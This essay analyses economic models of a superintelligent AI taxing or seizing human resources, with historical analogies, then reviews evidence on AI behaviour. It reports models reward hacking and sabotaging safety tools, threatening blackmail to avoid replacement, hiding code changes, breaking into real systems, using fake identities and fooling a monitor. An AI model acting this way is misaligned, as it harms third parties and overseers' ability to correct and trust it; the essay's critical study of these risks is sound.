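In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026), the University of Mississippi economist Henry Thompson asks when a much stronger AI would take only part of what humans have. Lenin made that choice when he replaced the seizure of crops with a tax, which still took food from peasants but left them enough to make the next planting worthwhile. The AI in Thompson's model cares nothing for people. It tries to make as many paperclips as possible, which takes zinc, and humans own the zinc.

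Thompson works through four cases, each meant to be worse for humans than the last. At first people can punish the AI, then they can only flee to another one, then they can't leave at all, and finally they face an AI with no long-term stake in them. He concludes that an AI would take everything only if people could neither punish it nor leave, and it cared little about the future. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) complains that people who predict AI doom have been slow to produce formal models, and welcomes Thompson's as a contribution to the literature rather than the final word.

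### Punishment and flight

In the first case, the AI can buy zinc or steal it. It gains most by stealing if nobody reacts, but punishment would leave it worse off than if it had bought the zinc. A government might fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access.

Whether that threat works depends on what punishment costs the people who impose it. Suppose an AI's theft of zinc would cost them $10,000. If punishing the AI costs $4,000, they will do it, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. If punishing it costs $50,000, they will put up with the theft. As in Anderson and McChesney's account of frontier wars, each side picks the cheaper option. An AI that people are able to switch off could therefore still escape punishment if hospitals and power stations depended on it so much that switching it off would do more damage than the theft.

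In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. If the local AI takes everything, people permanently move part of their zinc production to a rival's area. The AI may therefore prefer to take little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The idea comes from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that people move to the town whose taxes and services suit them best.

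Moving helps people only if the rival takes less, which Thompson says might happen if it needs less zinc or is kinder. People also have to be able to leave, and a ruler who profits from their work has a reason to stop them. In the early seventeenth century, many Russian peasants ran away to estates that offered better terms. The landowners who lost them petitioned the tsar, and the law code of 1649 let owners reclaim runaways however long ago they had left. Thompson accepts that AIs might collude in this way and covers the result in his third case.

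### Taxing or stealing

One AI now dominates, and humans have no choices left to make. The AI can take everything at once or tax humans by taking a share each year. It never trades, because it can get zinc through the tax without giving anything in return.

Suppose the AI gains *S* = 100 in the year it takes everything. People then have little reason to produce more, so it gets only *s* = 10 in each later year. If it taxes them instead, it gets *T* = 40 every year. Let δ be the weight it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. If δ is 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 to it now, and a gain of 100 in two years is worth 81.

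Taxing forever is worth

*T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − δ),

and stealing is worth

*S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that the AI does at least as well by taxing when

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

With these numbers, the AI taxes if 90δ is at least 60, which means δ must be at least about 0.67. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing is worth 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing is worth 110, so a less patient AI would take everything.

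The AI skims under the same condition in the second case, where its later income falls because people have left rather than because they have stopped working.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future. He adds that it might limit its own power, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, because people who trusted it would produce more.

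### Rulers who settled down

In the third case, the economist Mancur Olson was reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the early twentieth century. He noticed that people seemed to prefer Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord who taxed them heavily and continuously, to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed a place and left. Olson explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by leaving people a reason to work. He gains an encompassing interest in their output, so he protects them and may even build things they need.

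A ruler who takes a third of his subjects' income also gets a third of whatever a new canal adds to it, so he will pay $1 million for a canal only if it raises their income by at least $3 million, even though they would benefit from many canals that add less. He also keeps raising taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce what he collects.

Research in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo supports much of this. Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied what armed groups did when mineral prices rose. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky and hard to hide, so the groups settled at the mines, taxed the output and provided protection. Gold is easy to hide, so they settled in the villages where miners spent their money and taxed people there. Having such a group in charge made people better off on average.

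Olson thought these benefits would disappear if the ruler did not expect to last. A king who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. Olson suggested that subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they shouted "long live the king".

That is a problem for Thompson's argument about patience, because an AI that lives forever may still lose power. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance each year that a newer AI will replace it, and expects to get nothing after that, it can't sensibly give next year's takings a weight above 0.6, so in the example it would steal. An AI whose owners plan to shut it down is in the same position.

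*Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024) describes a rebel group that went from taxing villages to pillaging them. In 2009 the Congolese army drove the group, the Rwandan FDLR, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels retreated into nearby forest and pillaged the same villages for four to five years. There, the yearly rate of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points and that of rape by 18. The rebels wanted to steal, not to retake the villages or get revenge. They avoided places with soldiers and used informants to find out where there was something worth stealing. A villager explained that armed men who don't control a place for long prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

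The army had shortened the rebels' time horizon without disarming them. People who drove a hostile AI out of its data centers but left copies of it running elsewhere might make the same mistake. Thompson similarly warns about proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future so that they won't seek power or resist being switched off. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

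Olson was also more sceptical than Thompson about rulers who promise to limit themselves. No court can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, and Olson knew of no long succession of such rulers who had always respected their subjects' property.

An encompassing interest also requires a single taker, or several that act as one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI agents pursue measurable targets and divert resources to expand their own operations. If what they take grows faster than productivity, people have less left to consume, even while automated lawsuits and high-speed trading push official output sharply up. Just as White Wolf had little reason to protect a village, an agent with such a narrow target has little reason to protect the whole economy.

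### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. Humans respond by producing only what they need. An AI that wants more has to pay first, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has made. It will pay if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If trade is worth 50 to it and leaving people alone is worth 30, it must value later delivery at least 60 percent as much as immediate delivery.

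Thompson took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson, whose *Trading with Bandits* (2007) describes trade in west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Caravans of perhaps 70 or 80 people travelled inland to get ivory, rubber and beeswax for export. They controlled the supply of guns and could often have robbed the villages they visited. Villagers therefore kept little on hand and asked for payment before they went out to collect more. They often took it in alcohol, tobacco or cloth, which they used up before the caravan returned. Because the villagers then owed them goods, the traders had a reason to keep them alive and protect them from other caravans. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied close to $4 million a year of Angola's exports.

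Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders, so we have little evidence from the villagers themselves. His evidence also shows that credit did little to protect villages from traders who wanted slaves, because the people were already there to be seized. Travellers rarely mentioned credit in the first half of the century, when slaves mattered more to the trade, and often mentioned it later. Villages that held their wealth as livestock or enslaved people could still be plundered too. They charged peaceful caravans a tribute, which helped to cover their losses to violent ones. Debt could also lead to seizures, as when a trader took ten men and ten goats because a chief could not repay him.

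A stronger party can also get future goods by threatening people until they produce them. From the 1890s, agents of King Leopold II's Congo Free State forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men of a village brought in its quota, and soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. The humans in Thompson's model can always choose to make less zinc, but the Congolese villagers could not safely choose to collect less rubber.

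Thompson also changes the AI's payoffs between the third case and the fourth. In the third, the AI still gains more by robbing people who have already stopped producing much than by trading with them. In the fourth, it gains less by robbing them than by trading with them or leaving them alone. If the payoffs had kept their earlier order, the AI would never pay in advance. Thompson's reason for the change is that stealing next to nothing isn't worth the energy and attention. This is convincing for a caravan with weeks of walking ahead of it, but less so for an AI whose machines are already in the village.

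Oddly, the change also leaves people better off in the case that Thompson presents as the bleakest than under a patient ruler who taxes them, because people whom the AI pays in advance get their highest possible payoff.

### When the resources are worth more without the people

In the taxing case, Thompson assumes that the AI earns less each year after stealing than it would by taxing, so *s* is below *T*. His main reason is that people who have lost everything stop producing. He adds that a superintelligence would have better uses for its time than mining zinc, so it would leave such work to humans. This is the argument from comparative advantage again, and it fails once human work is worth less than the resources that keep people alive.

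He doesn't test what happens if the AI can run the mines itself, but his formula can cover that case with one change, which is to let the AI earn more from what it has seized. *S* stays at 100 and *T* at 40, so taxing is still worth 400 at δ = 0.9.

| Yearly gain after stealing (*s*) | Value of stealing at δ = 0.9 | The AI taxes if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 325 | 0.80 |
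| 35 | 415 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 640 | No value is high enough |

Once *s* reaches *T*, the AI steals however patient it is, because stealing gains it more in the first year and at least as much in every year after that. When *s* is 60, patience strengthens the incentive to steal, because a patient AI puts more weight on the later years, when it earns 60 instead of 40.

Patience could even cause the theft. Suppose the AI has to spend 80 on machines before it can use the mines, so it gains only 20 in the first year and 60 a year afterwards. An AI with δ = 0.3 would rather tax, which is worth about 57 to it, than steal, which is worth about 46. At any δ above 0.5 it prefers to steal. In this case Thompson's warning about short-sighted AIs is backwards, because the AI would clear people out only if it were far-sighted enough.

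The two versions of the formula match the two kinds of conquest described earlier. Taxing people paid better in central Mexico and Bengal, while driving them off the land paid better in Tasmania, where the sheep farmers planned to stay for generations. Olson noticed the same limit in much older societies. He thought hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer their neighbors or keep slaves, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to be worth guarding. If human labor became that unprofitable to an AI, the AI would have no reason to rule people, but it might still want the land and other resources they lived on.

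Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He assumes it would be indifferent to their resources and likely to hurt them only through side effects such as pollution, which humans might pay it to reduce. But an AI that has no use for human workers can still want land, metal and sunlight.

In this situation, people who flee leave behind the land the AI wanted, and if they refuse to produce zinc, the AI digs it up itself. Of his other protections, only punishment still works, because a fine or a power cut hurts the AI whether or not its victims are useful. Assadi's hope that AIs would punish one another for theft is therefore more relevant to people without jobs than anything in Thompson's last three cases.

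### Survival without welfare

Even if human labour stays valuable, Thompson's result guarantees people very little. He says that an AI enslaving people fits naturally into his model. In the formula, *T* is whatever the AI can take each year without ruining next year's output. That could be a modest tax, or all of a person's work beyond what keeps them alive and able to continue.

Slaveholders had a long-term stake in the people they owned, but how well it protected those people's lives depended partly on how cheaply they could be replaced. Jamaica's planters bought hundreds of thousands of captive Africans in the eighteenth century and worked many of them to death on sugar estates. Only about 310,000 enslaved people were alive there in 1834. The United States banned slave imports from 1808, and owners then depended on births. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly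 4 million in 1860. Enslaved people were still subject to whipping, rape and the sale of their children, none of which stopped their owners from making a profit.

Olson compared a settled ruler to a rancher who gives his cattle water and protection. He meant to contrast the ruler with a wolf, but ranchers also send their cattle to slaughter. Chicken farmers likewise have an encompassing interest in their flocks, and a flock can last forever no matter how badly the individual birds live.

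A better way of taking only part of the output can help the weaker party, as it did honeybees. European beekeepers used to kill many of their colonies with sulphur fumes to get the honey. Hives with removable frames, which spread from the 1850s, let them take some of the honey and keep the colony, which was worth more to them alive. Many beekeepers also clip the queen's wing so that a swarm can't follow her to a new home.

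Thompson treats humanity as a single player with a single payoff, which hides that this protection would be uneven. Olson's bandit forbids murder because each of his subjects pays tax, so he has much less reason to protect people too old or sick to work. Similarly, an AI could keep human output high for centuries while letting them die.

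## 2025 and 2026: whether being trained by people makes AIs different

The AI in Thompson's model pursues only paperclips because Thompson gave it that goal. Real developers also try to choose their AIs' goals, and they aim for something closer to helpfulness and honesty. Many optimists think AI differs from every historical comparison because people build AIs, train them on human writing and reward them for behaving well. Chickens did not train the farmers who keep them, and the Cherokees did not raise the Georgians who took their land.

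### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made an early version of this argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They thought people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helped our often violent ancestors gain status and have children, but it doesn't itself produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. AIs never went through natural selection, so they had no need for a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

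LeCun and Zador also took the behavior of Asian elephants, another intelligent animal, as a sign that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The females live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates.

This is a good reason not to expect an AI to conquer people for the pleasure of ruling them. But an AI could harm people without wanting to rule them, as Omohundro's chess robot does when it robs banks. In an online debate about the article, Stuart Russell imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it couldn't fetch coffee afterward. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Their main remaining disagreement was over whether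 engineers can reliably give an AI the goals and safeguards they intend.

### Breeding a friendly machine

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI development to the domestication of animals. The essay responds to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition among companies and armies amounts to natural selection and will make AIs selfish. It accepts that selection can act on software but argues that the result depends on who selects. Most dogs are friendly because people put down dogs that attack humans, or at least don't breed them. AI companies likewise hurry to fix a chatbot that encourages suicide.

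The essay defines an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, because many roam freely and choose their own mates. AIs count as domesticated because people still decide which ones to develop and release.

Breeding can change an animal's temperament quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes in a captive population. By the tenth generation 18 percent of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by the twentieth 35 percent did. His colleagues later bred a line of aggressive foxes the same way.

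The essay also quotes Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", which points to a weakness in the comparison. A breeder can see that a dog doesn't bite, but not why. Similarly, developers reward an AI for what it does, and may not be able to tell whether it cares about people or has only learned which behavior earns a reward.

The essay concedes that domestication is fairly superficial. After thousands of years of breeding, dogs still sometimes bite, and cattle still struggle when someone tries to slaughter them. The essay argues that developers should do better, and its model is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it. An AI, in this view, should object no more than the cow does when people switch it off. Nobody has shown that developers can reach this goal.

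Dog breeders also remain more powerful than their dogs. People can kill a dog that turns dangerous, and no breeder has produced an animal that became stronger than humanity. By the essay's definition, AIs would go feral once they designed and released their successors without human control. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia more than 3,000 years ago, and most of them now hunt for themselves and avoid people.

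### Claude's fondness for people

Assadi thinks training has already produced something like affection. On AXRP he said that AIs will probably love humans the way people love dogs, "at least at first", because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, already does. Filan replied that Claude is the model most like the social circle they grew up in, and that its fondness for people is little evidence about Grok or Gemini, which other companies make. Assadi accepted this but said Claude does show that developers know how to make an AI that loves people. Filan agreed only for AIs about as intelligent as current ones. Assadi did not want to rest his case for property rights on affection.

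Developers reward AIs for friendly conversation, so it is weak evidence of affection. Training can also have effects that nobody intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model on real programming tasks. The model learned to earn rewards by cheating. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. When the researchers told a model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less in other ways. They had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training goes wrong like this.

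AIs can also pick up bad behavior from what people write. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, Claude models threatened to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes the behavior came from internet text that portrays AIs as evil and eager to preserve themselves. AIs can apparently learn to imitate a survival instinct from stories, even though LeCun and Zador were right that they did not evolve one.

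Anthropic says its newer models no longer do this, which is evidence that developers can correct a fault once they find it. But case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog from summer 2026 describe faults that have appeared since, including models altering records and hiding a code change. In some cases a model acted against its user's instructions for its own reasons, such as protecting another AI.

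Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, considers it unlikely that AIs would feel loyalty to their makers, because caring for parents and children may be a product of biology. Van Belle has more confidence in a version of Good's Meta-Golden Rule, in which a superintelligence treats humans well because it hopes its own successor will do the same for it. But Van Belle has equally high confidence that superintelligences would put their own needs above those of less sentient species, and acknowledges having no empirical evidence for any of the paper's principles.

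### What models have learned about animals

Almost everything people have written about animals fits both the rule that humans matter most and the rule that the most intelligent beings matter most and may use the rest. Humans have been the most intelligent party in every real example, so the two rules have nearly always led to the same conclusion. An AI that learned the first rule would protect people, but one that learned the second might not once it was more intelligent than they were.

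Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, ran a test that comes close to separating these rules. They asked seven language models whether a dying human or a dying chimpanzee should get the only dose of a medicine, and varied how mentally capable each was. When the two were equally capable, all seven models had no preference. When the chimpanzee was more capable, five of the seven favored the chimpanzee. In an earlier study, American participants had favored the human every time.

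This is worrying, because a model that ranks lives by mental ability would presumably rank a superintelligence above people. But the questions drew attention to mental ability, which may have made the models give it more weight. In questions about a sinking boat that did not mention mental ability, the same models almost always chose to save one human over up to 100 dogs or pigs, a stronger preference than adults or children had shown. Because the two sets of questions differed in this way, it is unclear which rule the models follow.

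The largest part of the study used 1,003 statements that treat animals as things for people to use, such as praise for a soft pigskin jacket. On average, 17 models classed 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34 percent as morally wrong. They classed statements about fur as wrong most often, at 49 percent, and statements about meat least often, at 28 percent, which roughly matches Western custom.

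More capable models were not consistently kinder. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet judged 30, 19 and 21 percent of the statements wrong. This is only weak evidence against the hope that kindness grows with intelligence, because companies also changed their training methods between versions.

Custom also seems to explain which animals the models protected. Jotautaitė and colleagues prompted four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. The models complied with about 59 percent of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, and refused 95 percent of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent than dogs, but the people whose writing trained these models mostly eat pigs and keep dogs as pets.

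*Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first standardized test of the risk that language models will harm animals. Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* presents a redesigned version that grades moral reasoning. The website *Which AI Cares Most About Animals?* compares five models on 13 kinds of moral reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 has the highest score, 69.4 percent. But a model can write well about animals without doing anything for them. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* points out that nearly any AI will say it cares about animals, because that is the expected answer.

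### Booking a bullfight

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do rather than what they write by having ten models act as travel agents. In one scenario, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model can choose from seven outings. Two involve fighting bulls, and the other five, including a flamenco show, do no harm to animals. A model choosing at random would pick a harmless outing about 71 percent of the time. Across all 13 scenarios, random choice would avoid harm to animals 65 percent of the time on average.

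No model did better than that. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harming animals in 64.7 percent of its 156 trials, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each did so in 19 percent. The models then worked for a fictional company that said it cared about people, animals and places. All ten improved, by between 17 and 77 percentage points. Opus 4.8 rose to 94 percent, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash rose from 21 to 69 percent.

The low scores are weaker evidence of indifference to animals than they appear. Brazilek and colleagues designed the scenarios so that the harmful outing best matched each request. A human travel agent who gave customers what they wanted would probably score badly too, though nobody has yet tested this. The models may have been more obedient than indifferent to animals, which would also help explain why they improved so much when the company's values changed.

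The models' choices also seem to follow public opinion. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii in 83 percent of trials, but avoided a marine park in Orlando in only 1 percent. They were generally more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare.

If these results carry over to more powerful AIs, those AIs would treat a weaker party well when people had criticized its mistreatment or when whoever gave the orders cared about that party. This is reassuring for humans as long as they write the text AIs learn from and give AIs their orders, but less so if AIs eventually learn mostly from other AIs and take orders from them.

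### The Shepherd Test

In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose the Shepherd Test, which would test how an AI treats weaker agents under its control. They did not try it on any model.

In the main example, a household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that often malfunctions and a simulated pet that needs charging. The stronger robot earns rewards only for running the household well and has no rules for how to treat the others. Observers would watch whether it cares for them, controls them and uses them for its own ends, and whether it can justify what it does.

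The proposed test has an odd pass mark. It scores the AI from 0 to 1 on how much it uses weaker agents, controls them, cares for them without benefit to itself, and preserves itself. To pass, the AI needs scores well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation, but only a limited amount of care. A robot that scored 0.9 on those three and 0.4 on care could pass, while one that scored 0.9 on care and 0.1 on use would fail for exploiting weaker agents too little. The formula also has no score for moral justification, although Bouneffouf and colleagues call it crucial.

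They designed the test to recognize an AI that relates to weaker beings as people relate to animals. They write that an AI that passed would also avoid "domesticating" humans, but the formula doesn't require this. Passing would be better evidence that an AI is dangerous than that it is safe. The household experiment could still be useful if researchers reported the four scores separately and checked whether the AI still cared for weaker beings when doing so conflicted with its other goals.

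### Breaking into other people's systems

Assadi's case for property rights depends more on whether AIs respect what belongs to others than on whether they love people, and some direct evidence about that emerged in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The company later found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million records of its models' activity found no others as serious.

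The models were taking security tests in which they had to break into a practice target. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. They also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that this explanation was too generous to the models. It instead blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task.

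The company was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers restarted the model from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. It generally continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Permission therefore had some effect on its behavior, although it hadn't checked whether it was authorized.

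Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that the models had any goal beyond completing the task, or that they tried to hide what they had done. That fits LeCun and Zador's view that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. It also fits Omohundro's warning, because the models used other people's systems only as a means of completing the task.

A worse case occurred in a security test for which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model used fake identities and was severely dishonest. The absence of concealment in the other four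 cases therefore can't be taken as a general rule.

Milder cases occurred in other evaluations and in Anthropic's everyday use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. The company considered the impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

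These incidents show that human training does not guarantee respect for other people's property, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often AIs will fail to respect it. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, while in the security tests, models were asked to break in and ran without the usual safeguards.

There is also some evidence that developers can train the fault out. In a simulated version of one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Better training may have improved them, or they may have detected the test. If they detected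 it, they might still take harmful actions outside of testing.

Developers also have to notice a fault before they can correct it. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how serious the problem was, and its investigators could not find a single cause in the training. One type of automated monitor would have missed the worst of the four cases because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated.

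A much stronger AI might be better at recognizing a real system and leaving it alone, or better at finding excuses and hiding what it had done. It could also gain far more from a theft than the Claude models could. Those models owned nothing, so their behavior doesn't test Assadi's prediction about AIs that have property.
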